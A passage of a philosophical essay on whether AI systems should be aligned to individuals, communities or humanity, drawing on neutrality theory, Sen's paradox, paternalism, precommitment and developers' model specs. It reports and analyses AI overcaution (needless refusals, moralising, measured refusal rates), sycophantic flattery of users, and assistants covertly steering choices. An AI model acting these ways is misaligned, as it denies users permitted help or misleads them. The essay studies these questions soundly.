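If $G$ has full rank, the users' weights cover every direction. A two-by-two matrix has full rank when its determinant is not zero. When everyone has weights (1, 1), every entry of $G$ is 1 and the determinant is zero. If half the users have weights (1, 0) instead, the determinant is 0.25, so $G$ has full rank. Disagreement among users therefore helps the system learn what each of them wants. A developer that recruits annotators with similar outlooks loses this benefit, even if it later collects plenty of data from each customer.

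Kang proves that when the condition holds, the total loss of a system that simply acts on its best current estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. The data needed to bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ grow only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. When the condition fails, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

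These results depend on strong background assumptions, including that every user has a favourite answer to each request that beats the rest by a fixed margin, although near-ties are common in real preference data. Kang derives the result for a fixed dataset from these assumptions alone, without invoking diversity, so the margin may matter more than the paper's emphasis suggests.

A system may need many answers from each user even if its total loss is limited. Kang's main simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user. The theorem also covers a fixed set of users, so we can't use it to predict how quickly a system could learn about a new user.

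### What the data leave open

A developer might use these methods to choose the unit by trying every grouping and keeping the one that predicts best, but the result would depend on which mistakes the developer counted. The daughter shows how long she likes answers to be in almost every conversation, but may ask about her duty to her father only once a year. A count of correct predictions would therefore mostly measure how well each grouping predicts the length she likes, although she would surely mind bad advice about her father more than an answer of the wrong length.

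Better prediction can also conflict with other aims. In the MovieLens test, accuracy was highest with 25 clusters, and the gap between clusters was smallest with 20. More data on films could make both figures more precise, but a developer would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Similarly, the daughter's congregation and her age group might be equally useful for guessing what she wants, but she may be happy for an assistant to use one and object to the other.

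A shortage of data is also a weak reason for giving authority to a larger group, because partial pooling makes up for some of the shortage and the rest shrinks as people use their assistants. After two years of nightly conversations, her assistant may know her preferences better than any survey could predict, but her father would still have just as much at stake in its advice.

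## Does liberal neutrality settle the choice?

An assistant may know the daughter well, but that does not show that her values should guide its advice. One argument that they should comes from liberal neutrality, the view that an authority should not favour one conception of the good life over another. A conception of the good life is a person's view of what makes life worth living, such as serving God, raising a family or making art.

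Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls gave the doctrine its best-known modern forms, and both were writing about the state. Dworkin argued in 1978 that citizens disagree about what gives life value, so a government that prefers one answer doesn't treat them as equals. Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), saw such disagreement as a permanent feature of free societies and held that the state should do nothing intended to promote one overall view of life and morality over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes another common version, in which the state should not justify its actions by appealing to ideas of the good about which reasonable people disagree.

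### Aim, justification and effect

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, defines three forms of neutrality, shown here with invented chatbot examples.

| Form | An authority breaches it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | it adopts a policy in order to make one conception of the good more or less successful | A developer trains its chatbot to win users over to family life |
| Justification | its basic reason for a policy includes a judgment about what a conception is worth | A developer limits help with gambling because it thinks gamblers waste their lives |
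| Effect | its policy makes one conception more or less successful, and it does nothing to offset this for the others | A chatbot gives everyone the same facts about contraception, and a faith that forbids it loses members |

Patten thinks the first two forms permit too much. Under both, a government would count as neutral if it established a state church to make citizens more obedient, without believing the religion or aiming to spread it. Neutrality of effect is too strict, since it would rule out even freedom of speech, which makes unpopular ways of living harder to maintain.

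Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate each conception of the good equally. Suppose a council opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The council has treated both groups alike even though only one gets to play. Patten thinks there is a strong reason to be neutral in this way, but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

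### From neutrality to the individual

The argument for aligning an AI system to each user can be set out in five steps:

1. An authority should not favour one conception of the good life over another.
2. This binds a developer whose chatbot advises many people, as it binds a state.
3. A chatbot fitted to humanity, a nation or a community favours the conceptions that prevail there.
4. A chatbot fitted to each user's own values favours none.
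5. The developer should therefore fit its chatbot to each user.

The argument doesn't support choosing a still smaller unit, the moment, because a conception of the good is a lasting view, unlike the daughter's anger at her brother tonight.

### May an authority promote good ways of living?

The philosopher Joseph Raz rejected the first step. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he defended perfectionism, the view that the state may promote valuable ways of life. He warned that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". He also thought that some conceptions of the good are worthless and that governments may discourage them.

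Raz was still a liberal. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes him as combining liberalism with perfectionism, and Raz held that many incompatible ways of life are good. A school's AI tutor shows the appeal of his view. If the tutor followed each pupil's existing values, it would never try to interest a bored teenager in poetry, though most parents would expect it to.

Defenders of neutrality answer that people's ideas of the good are so central to who they are that official disapproval marks them as lesser citizens. A perfectionist can reply that people can revise these ideas, and that giving them reasons respects this ability. That reply works for a tutor that argues openly for poetry, but not for one that quietly slants its answers.

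Neutralists and perfectionists often agree in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle of neutrality that a perfectionist could accept. Under this principle, the state should support two ways of life equally if people in the society follow both and reason can't rank them. Devotion to an ailing father and a fuller life of one's own seem to be such a pair, so a follower of Raz might also let the daughter decide whether to take the month away. The two sides would disagree about a user who wanted to spend every evening on slot machines.

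Someone must then judge which lives are worthwhile, and a developer, unlike an elected government, doesn't answer to voters. Raz's objection therefore weakens the case for neutrality as a general rule but gives companies little justification for promoting their own ideals.

### Does neutrality bind a company?

Patten argues that the state should be neutral for reasons of fairness. If a council builds an expensive lacrosse stadium from general taxes and nothing comparable for people with other interests, those who don't care for lacrosse have less money for what they do value. He holds that this reason for neutrality doesn't apply to individuals in the same way.

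Liberal neutrality also doesn't apply straightforwardly to companies. A developer can't tax or imprison anyone, and a church wrongs nobody by offering its members a chatbot that urges them to pray. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) say that the principles of neutrality extend to private AI developers, but they offer little argument for this. They also point out that American companies have free speech rights.

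The comparison with a state gets stronger as a system becomes harder to avoid. Someone who must use a benefits office's chatbot to claim an allowance can't switch to another. Patten's argument about taxes also applies directly to a publicly funded model such as Switzerland's Apertus. The second step is weak for a commercial chatbot with several rivals, though a company may still have good reasons to choose neutrality.

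### Shared rules for justice

Rawls's own theory suggests that a shared standard need not carry a conception of the good, contrary to what the third step assumes. He puts justice first, and the state may tax people to secure it whether or not they want to pay. He turns to extras that only some citizens value after justice is secured, and he thinks those who benefit should pay for them.

On this reading, neutrality supports shared rules about what people owe one another and leaves individuals to decide only what makes a good life. Like narrow national laws, such rules could protect the father's money and medical records and still let the daughter decide about the month away. Patten adds that the state has no reason to be neutral towards ideas of a good life that are hostile to other people's self-determination, meaning their ability to pursue their own. A user whose ideal marriage involves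 controlling his wife couldn't appeal to neutrality to demand help with it.

This fits Rawls and Patten better than the argument for the individual does, and it resembles Gabriel's search for principles that people can accept for different reasons. But it doesn't settle which larger unit should set the rules. Rawls was thinking of a single society, while some rules of justice, such as human rights, may be for humanity as a whole to set.

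Neutrality also requires a line between justice and the good, and people disagree about where to draw it. The daughter may see the month away as a choice about how to live, while her brother may see it as an injustice to their father. A chatbot takes her side if it leaves the matter to her, and his if it holds her to a common duty. Neutrality can't settle their disagreement, because it applies only after someone has drawn the line.

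### Sen's liberal paradox

Leaving private matters to individuals can also conflict with what everyone involved prefers. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that some choices are nobody else's business, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences.

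The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* retells his example. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would most like to see Prude shocked. Prude would rather suffer the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Suppose each decides whether to read it:

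- Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
- Prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
- Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

The three rankings form a circle, so any choice goes against one of them. If Lewd and Prude each had an assistant fitted to their own values and decided only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and Prude wouldn't, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

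Sen proved that no rule can work for every set of preferences, avoid such circles, follow unanimous preferences and also give even two people the final say over one private choice each.

One reply is to set aside meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private affairs. Without them, the conflict in the example disappears. Another reply is that Sen misdescribes rights, because a right to read a book lets Lewd choose whether to read it but needn't determine how society ranks the outcomes. Lewd and Prude could also agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, although Prude would be tempted to break the agreement.

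Most people would probably let Lewd read the book, because the unanimous preference comes from each wanting to interfere with the other. The example still shows that we can't defend the individual as the unit by claiming that it always gives people what they prefer. Meddlesome preferences also matter for pooled training, because annotators often judge answers to requests they would never make, so their ratings partly reflect what they think other people should read.

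### People who value communal authority

Some people think elders, clergy or the family should decide important questions. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Rawls's starting point favours an individualistic ideal, in which the best thing for a person is to pursue their own path without interference. *Justice After Identity* describes related criticisms. Communitarians argue that Rawls detaches people from the communities that shape them. Feminist critics say that theories about independent adults neglect care, dependency and power within families, which are the daughter's circumstances.

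A defender of the fourth step can reply that an assistant fitted to a user who values communal authority will respect that authority. If the daughter believes her family's elders should decide about the month, the assistant can suggest that she ask them. The developer need not aim to weaken the elders or think less of her way of life.

The effects may still be unequal. A life under communal authority needs other people to take part, just as cricketers need enough players to use the council's field. If the daughter's cousins all have assistants that help them follow their own plans, the elders may lose their influence, which would make it harder for her to live a communal life even if she wanted to.

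Patten would not call this unfair in itself. He bases neutrality on people's interest in living by the conception of the good they actually hold, and he accepts that this starting point is not neutral. Admitting this answers the charge of hidden bias, but it gives someone who rejects self-determination no reason to agree. His argument is more convincing as a defence of the cousins, since the elders have no claim to obedience from people who no longer share their views.

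Those who want to stay could ask for more. Patten describes an "evenhanded" approach, in which a town that builds a skateboard park also tries to provide pools and squash courts. Similarly, a developer could offer a shared assistant to groups whose members all choose one, and personal assistants to everyone else. If it offered only personal assistants because it thought self-directed lives were better, it would breach neutrality of justification.

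### Approximating political neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible for AI because moderate views are political positions too, tolerance is itself a value, and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. Training data and annotators also introduce bias, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer. These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

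Following Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Can withhold information people need |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts instead | Can confuse users or imply approval of the status quo |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
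| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling an answer as biased | The answer may still persuade |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Ignores what a particular user wants |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own bias | May reinforce that bias |
| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's biases | Leaves the biases in place |
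| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Most current systems lean the same way |

Uniform neutrality suits a shared unit, and reflective neutrality suits the individual. Fisher and colleagues rate uniform neutrality as fairer and reflective neutrality as better for users' control. Both count as approximations of neutrality, so a developer can't choose between the units by appealing to neutrality alone.

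Their experiments tested only single answers. They decided in advance which technique suited each kind of question, then compared models' answers with those choices. They chose a direct answer for questions about voting and about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration, refusal for harmful requests, and a range of views or a labelled opinion for contested political questions. This resembles the division between justice and the good, because it exempts basic rights from the chatbot's neutrality.

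GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices. It gave a range of views on 99.3% of political questions and refused every harmful request, but answered only 64.6% of the rights questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of the rights questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of political questions, and Llama 3.3 did so on 8%. GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, and human checks of a small sample found 75% agreement. The models are old, so the test's method is now more useful than its ranking of them.

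### Does alignment have to lean left?

If the usual aims of alignment favour one side, a chatbot's default values are not neutral even before it adapts to anyone. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that these aims inevitably favour the left. Developers train models to be harmless and honest. In practice, Hagendorff says, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are mainly progressive concerns. Honesty means following scientific evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and he says the far right rejects that evidence more often. He concludes that researchers who treat the resulting lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

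Hagendorff's own account gives a reason to doubt that the lean is inevitable. He accepts that a conservative might add loyalty, authority and sanctity to the list of values, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models give care and fairness more weight, relative to those three values, than people do. But leaving them out is a choice, since a model could be honest about vaccines and still take seriously a user's view that she should obey her father. People on both sides of disputes such as abortion also appeal to harm.

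The evidence on where the lean comes from is mixed. Hagendorff attributes it to the later stages of training. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left on a political quiz, and suggests that the source is the text models first learn from. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English, while some models gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Harmlessness and honesty alone don't easily explain a lean that changes with the language.

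*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) questions the measurements because many studies make a model agree or disagree with political statements, which rules out a balanced answer. Tam instead gave 84 unfinished sentences to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after alignment training. Before training, it continued them in partisan voices from both sides, calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, "a disaster". After training, its answers on political subjects were balanced.

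This weakens Hagendorff's premise, since he relies on the number of studies that found a lean while accepting that many used poor methods. If the studies share a flaw, having more of them adds little evidence. But Tam tested only one model, from 2024, and forced choices are not always artificial. A user who asks which of two policies to support may insist on an answer, and then the model's default matters.

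Developers can also change the default. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which users saw a left-leaning slant in several popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. This neutrality may be shallow, because Tam found that training had left the model's internal representation of partisanship intact. Tam warns that inferring and amplifying a user's political identity can bring partisan answers back. An assistant built for reflective neutrality would deliberately infer and amplify a user's identity in much the same way.

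### Thick models of value

The argument for the individual also tends to treat people's preferences as their values. Neutrality concerns ideas of the good life, and much of what preference data record has little to do with those. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of options mixes values with impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure. For example, the data don't show whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or fear of a boss.

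A ranking also omits people's reasons. If one group puts free speech above limits on harmful speech and another does the opposite, the data show only a difference in taste, even though the groups may have arguments that could change each other's minds. Written principles such as Claude's constitution can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too loose, because it doesn't specify what a value is or how values fit together, and people can fill it with slogans.

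Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would give values an explicit structure, keep them separate from passing wants, and record how one value supports another. For example, someone may value health in order to be there for their children. When a user asks for health advice, an assistant might find out that she wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. They compare the structure to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without telling them what to say, and they say that the approach imposes no single vision of a good life.

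That claim is only partly convincing. To separate a value from a fad or an addiction, someone has to decide what counts as a value, and Edelman and colleagues suggest starting with things most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love, responsibility and community. A hermit's or a gambler's way of life might fail that test. The proposal is therefore closer to a mild form of Raz's perfectionism than to strict neutrality, though this may be reasonable if it avoids treating compulsive scrolling as someone's idea of a good life.

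Thick models could treat people who value communal authority more fairly than preference data do. If the daughter asks her elders about the month away, a record of her choices might show only that she often changes her plans after talking to them. A thick model could record that she defers to them because she thinks a family should decide such things together, and an assistant could then tell her deference apart from giving in to pressure. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Even a working version would give a developer better information about the daughter's and her brother's values without providing a reason to follow hers over his, or his over hers.

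## When may a system override what its user wants?

Even when a system takes its standard from one person, it may have grounds to expect that she will regret what she asks for. Refusing her for her own sake is paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not to be confused with Ronald Dworkin) sets three conditions for it:

- The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented to it.
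- The reason for it is that it will do the person good or save them from harm.

An act is paternalistic only if all three conditions hold. If the daughter's assistant refuses to help her empty her father's bank account, the refusal isn't paternalistic, because it protects him. If the assistant tells her that the airline won't refund a cheap ticket, she is as free as before. But if the assistant leaves the cheap ticket off the list because it predicts that she will want a refund, it has interfered, even though she may never notice.

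### Soft and hard, means and ends

Suppose the daughter has high blood pressure and asks the assistant to order liquorice supplements, which can raise it. A soft paternalist would hold up the order only to check that she knows about the risk and is choosing freely. John Stuart Mill gives the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. A hard paternalist would still refuse the daughter's order after she said she knew the risk and wanted the supplements anyway.

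A separate distinction is whether a refusal interferes with the user's means or her ends. If she wants liquorice because she mistakenly believes it will lower her blood pressure, a refusal interferes only with her means. If she knows it can raise her blood pressure but cares more about her digestion, a refusal overrides her ends. Interference with means is easier to defend because the goal is her own. It can still be hard paternalism, for instance if she has read the evidence and insists that the doctors are wrong.

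### Mill's case against interference

Mill's harm principle holds that the only good reason for using power over a competent adult against their will is to prevent harm to others. Friends may warn, argue and plead, but not compel. Mill argued that people usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about how their lives turn out, while a society that interferes relies on general presumptions that may not fit the case. He also argued that people develop judgment by using it, and that "experiments in living" let everyone see which ways of life work.

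A personal assistant weakens the argument from knowledge. After two years of nightly conversations, it doesn't have to rely on general presumptions about the daughter, and it may know far more than she does about blood pressure. But its developer has much less at stake in her life than she does, and may have a strong interest in keeping her subscription. Mill's other reasons are unaffected. Someone who never makes decisions gets no practice at making them, however accurate the assistant is, and a system that steered millions of users away from unusual choices would leave everyone with fewer kinds of life to learn from.

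Mill was mainly writing about compulsion, though. A chatbot that won't order a burger doesn't stop anyone from walking to a restaurant, so its refusal is a much smaller intrusion than a law. The intrusion grows as people hand over more tasks to the system, and an assistant that runs someone's bank account and calendar could come close to compelling them.

### How paternalism arises between units

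Aligning a system to any unit larger than the individual can make it paternalistic. A country that bars chatbots from helping adults gamble, for their own good, puts the nation's judgment above the gambler's. A developer that imposes the same rule worldwide does so in the name of humanity.

A system can also override what a person wants now in favour of what she would want on reflection, as when the assistant refuses to write the daughter's angry message to her brother because she would regret it. This seems gentler than overriding her with her neighbours' opinions, since the judgment is supposed to be hers, but in practice the system is usually guessing what her judgment would be.

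Dworkin's second condition also leaves open when a person has to consent. Holding someone today to the consent they gave last week is paternalistic if only today's consent counts, but not if last week's does. Whether a refusal is paternalistic can therefore depend on whether the unit of alignment is the individual or the moment.

### A user who asks to be refused

On Sunday, a man asks his assistant to refuse if he tries to order unhealthy food during the week. On Wednesday night he asks for a burger.

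He may have changed his mind without learning anything new. Economists call people present-biased if they give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose the burger brings 6 points of pleasure on the night and 8 points of discomfort and regret the next day, and he counts everything later than today at 60% of its value. On Sunday both lie in the future, so he discounts them equally and decides against the burger. On Wednesday he discounts only the discomfort and regret, which now count for 4.8, so he orders it. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) found this kind of reversal in office workers, who chose far more unhealthy snacks for immediate eating than they had chosen a week ahead.

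But he might have a good reason to order the food on Wednesday, such as his birthday. Suppose he makes ten such requests over a few months. Seven are cravings he will regret the next morning, and three are choices he will stand by. If the assistant reminds him of his rule and asks whether he still wants the food, he drops three of the seven cravings. If it waits 20 minutes before ordering, five of them pass. Either way, he keeps to the three choices he will stand by.

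| Response | Requests out of ten that end as he would want the next morning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obey him now | 3 | Seven meals he regrets |
| Obey his earlier request | 7 | Three refusals he resents |
| Ask | 6 | A question every time |
| Delay | 8 | Three meals arrive late |

With these invented figures, refusing outright beats delaying only if more than seven in nine requests are cravings. Asking works less well because a craving strong enough to make him break his rule will often make him confirm the order too. Neither asking nor delaying requires the assistant to guess which requests are cravings.

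The table measures success by what he thinks the next morning, which already gives his reflective self authority. If it measured success by what he wants at the time, obeying him immediately would score ten out of ten. His instruction on Sunday makes the next-morning standard reasonable. Without that instruction, even the delay would rest on someone else's idea of what is good for him.

### When an earlier self has authority

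Restricting one's own later choices is called precommitment. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after the best-known case, in which Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the Sirens. His earlier self has a strong claim to be obeyed because he foresaw the pleas, knew why they would be worthless, and made the arrangement last only as long as the danger.

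Some people want such arrangements, and they can work. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their own money until a date or savings goal they had chosen, and 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. But people can misjudge which commitments they can keep. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), John studied a Philippine savings contract with regular instalments and a penalty for stopping, and 55% of the people who took it up defaulted.

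In a harder case from Parfit, a young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. If he does beg her in middle age, he will be acting on new convictions rather than a craving. An assistant that held someone to the political views they had in their twenties would be much harder to defend than one that delayed a burger.

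An earlier instruction therefore has the most authority when the person was calm and informed, expected this kind of request, and has learned nothing relevant since. But people aren't always calm when they give the earlier instruction. Read and van Leeuwen found that people choosing a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often if they were hungry when they chose. Someone with an eating disorder might instead tell an assistant to refuse all requests for food, and then the later, hungry self should prevail. Letting people cancel the instruction after a short wait protects them against both kinds of mistake.

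### Nudges, and whether a model can avoid them

Delaying an order makes a choice slightly harder without taking it away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend measures of this kind in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. In their main example, children in a school cafeteria take more of whatever food is at eye level. Somebody has to decide where the food goes, so Thaler and Sunstein would arrange it to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

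Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, object that some nudges work by exploiting flaws in people's reasoning. People keep all their options but have less control over how they evaluate them. The economist Robert Sugden objects to the phrase "as judged by themselves" because it assumes that each person has one settled judgment underneath their mistakes. The man with the burger judges differently on Sunday and Wednesday, and showing that Sunday's judgment is the true one would take a further argument. A nudge can also serve the interests of whoever designs it. A cafeteria could put its most profitable food at eye level, and a developer could choose whatever default keeps people talking to its system.

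Nudges may have only modest effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, found that nudges tested by two large American nudge units increased the encouraged behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic trials.

A chatbot can't avoid defaults. If someone asks for dinner ideas, one of them has to come first, and even a random order is a policy. Asking the user to choose a policy takes time and is itself a default. Paternalism is still avoidable, despite the cafeteria argument, because Dworkin's third condition concerns the reason for an act. A developer could have the chatbot list dinners by how well they match the request. Some users might eat worse as a result, but nobody would have arranged the list for their own good. This is also the difference between neutrality of effect, which no developer can achieve, and neutrality of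 justification. A chatbot can also explain the order of its list and change it if the user objects, which partly answers Hausman and Welch's complaint.

### What developers tell their models

In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview" and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs, which is close to Mill's position. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write themselves.

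Askell and Carlsmith also list paternalistic faults, including needless warnings, unrequested moralising, condescension about people's ability to decide, and watering down an answer without saying so. They suggest imagining two journalists, one writing about harm done by AI and the other about preachy AI, and checking that neither would want to report the answer.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the new version's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

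*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage on paternalism that closely fits the daughter's situation. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval, and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

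Both companies would apparently let the daughter send the message to her brother after a word of caution. But Askell and Carlsmith make wellbeing a separate consideration and leave Claude to weigh it against autonomy, while OpenAI's passage treats wellbeing in terms of what users themselves would decide. Mowshowitz sees a wider contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and regrets that OpenAI has dropped its instruction to "love humanity". Anthropic's approach gives a model more room both to respond to distress that nobody has mentioned and to meddle.

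The burger case shows how much both texts leave to judgment. OpenAI's passage bars a model from acting on a predicted decision, but the man actually gave his instruction on Sunday. In Anthropic's terms, what he would endorse on reflection may favour the Sunday instruction, while his right to decide what he eats favours what he wants on Wednesday. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Models also don't always follow these texts. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

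### Errors in both directions

A system can refuse too much or give in too easily. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in the model Qwen 3.6-27B. They had the model write pairs of moral dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. They then trained it on these dilemmas, with the model grading its own answers against a specification based partly on Claude's constitution.

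| | Before training | After training on its best answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmless request | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Ended on the correct answer after the user challenged it | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

On the refusal test, which contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model refused between two and four each time, a negligible difference. Its final answer was wrong on about one question in seven, although it may have been wrong on some of these before the user objected. On another test, training the model on its best answers cut its score for carrying out harmful tasks from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100 and barely changed its score on similar harmless tasks. A developer can therefore make a model firmer without making it refuse many more harmless requests.

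A low refusal rate doesn't rule out paternalism, because the test doesn't count lectures or needless warnings. Tests with correct answers also miss the flattery people get when they ask for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. A developer that removes the flattery goes against what these users like at the time but hardly restricts their liberty, so the change doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition.

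A system can sometimes serve a user's deeper aim without refusing a request. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Dawn, an assistant that observes someone's computer use and infers the motives behind it. If a student has ChatGPT do her homework but wants to learn the subject, such an assistant could protect study time in her calendar. Twelve people let Dawn observe them for at least four days and then rated its proposed actions. They judged that actions based on inferred motives met their underlying needs better than the alternatives and were about as useful immediately.

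In a separate test, the inferred motives scored 1.30 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3, while an existing method that stayed closer to what people had visibly done scored 1.72. An assistant that overrides someone based on a motive it has inferred needs to be more accurate than one that offers to block out an hour for study.

### Aligning AI to human flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (May 2026) that safety training teaches a model what to avoid but not what to aim for. They say that following users' preferences doesn't fill this gap, because people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. *Positive Alignment* proposes that AI systems support human flourishing, much as a doctor promotes health while leaving the patient free to reject the advice. Developers would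 select training data that show good relationships and moral reasoning, build systems that remember people's long-term projects, and test whether users become more capable or more dependent.

The main objection to this is that someone has to define flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories, which equate a good life with pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of goods such as friendship and achievement, or excellence of character. They would draw on all four. But pleasure favours the burger, self-mastery favours refusing it, and satisfying desires could favour either, depending on whether Sunday's or Wednesday's desires count. A system that combined the theories would have to weigh them against one another, and whoever set the weights would decide what counts as flourishing.

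Laukkonen and colleagues accept that flourishing is poorly defined and that nobody can align a system from "a view from nowhere", so they would let users and communities decide. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Under their proposal, many institutions would adapt models in different ways, and a user who wanted a system that simply followed instructions could choose one.

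This answer works well for the man who gave Sunday's instruction, at least until he tries to withdraw it. It is weaker for decisions made before any user makes a choice. The proposal begins with the data for a model's earliest training, where filters would have to distinguish "mere politeness" from "genuine moral depth" without any user having authorised them. Many people also keep whatever default they are given, so a developer's idea of flourishing would guide people who had never asked for guidance. Developers would struggle to check the results, because most existing tests of flourishing score single answers, but dependence can take months to develop.

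Laukkonen and colleagues reply that ordinary safety training also contains hidden values. A model that refuses to help build a bomb but helps someone run a factory farm reflects a view of what matters. That is true, but people disagree much less about some of these values than others. Nearly everyone wants a warning about carbon monoxide, while few would agree on whether a month away would make the daughter a better person. A developer can defend the warning as a default for everyone, but would do better to offer guidance on her character as a setting she can turn on, inspect and turn off.

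## Does alignment to individuals create filter bubbles?

Users might each choose their assistant's settings with care and still end up, as a society, hearing mostly their own opinions. The activist Eli Pariser called this kind of isolation a filter bubble in the early 2010s, when people mainly worried about search engines and social media. For a personal assistant to create one, four things have to happen:

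- Inference: the system works out the user's views.
- Tailoring: it changes its answers to fit them.
- Narrowing: the user meets less variety of opinion.
- Belief change: the user's beliefs move further in the same direction, or harden.

Any step in this chain can fail. Suppose the daughter asks whether the state should pay for care homes like her father's. An assistant that knew her politics but gave her the same arguments it gave everyone else would not put her in a bubble. Even tailored arguments would matter less if she also read a newspaper with opposing views.

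### What social media research found

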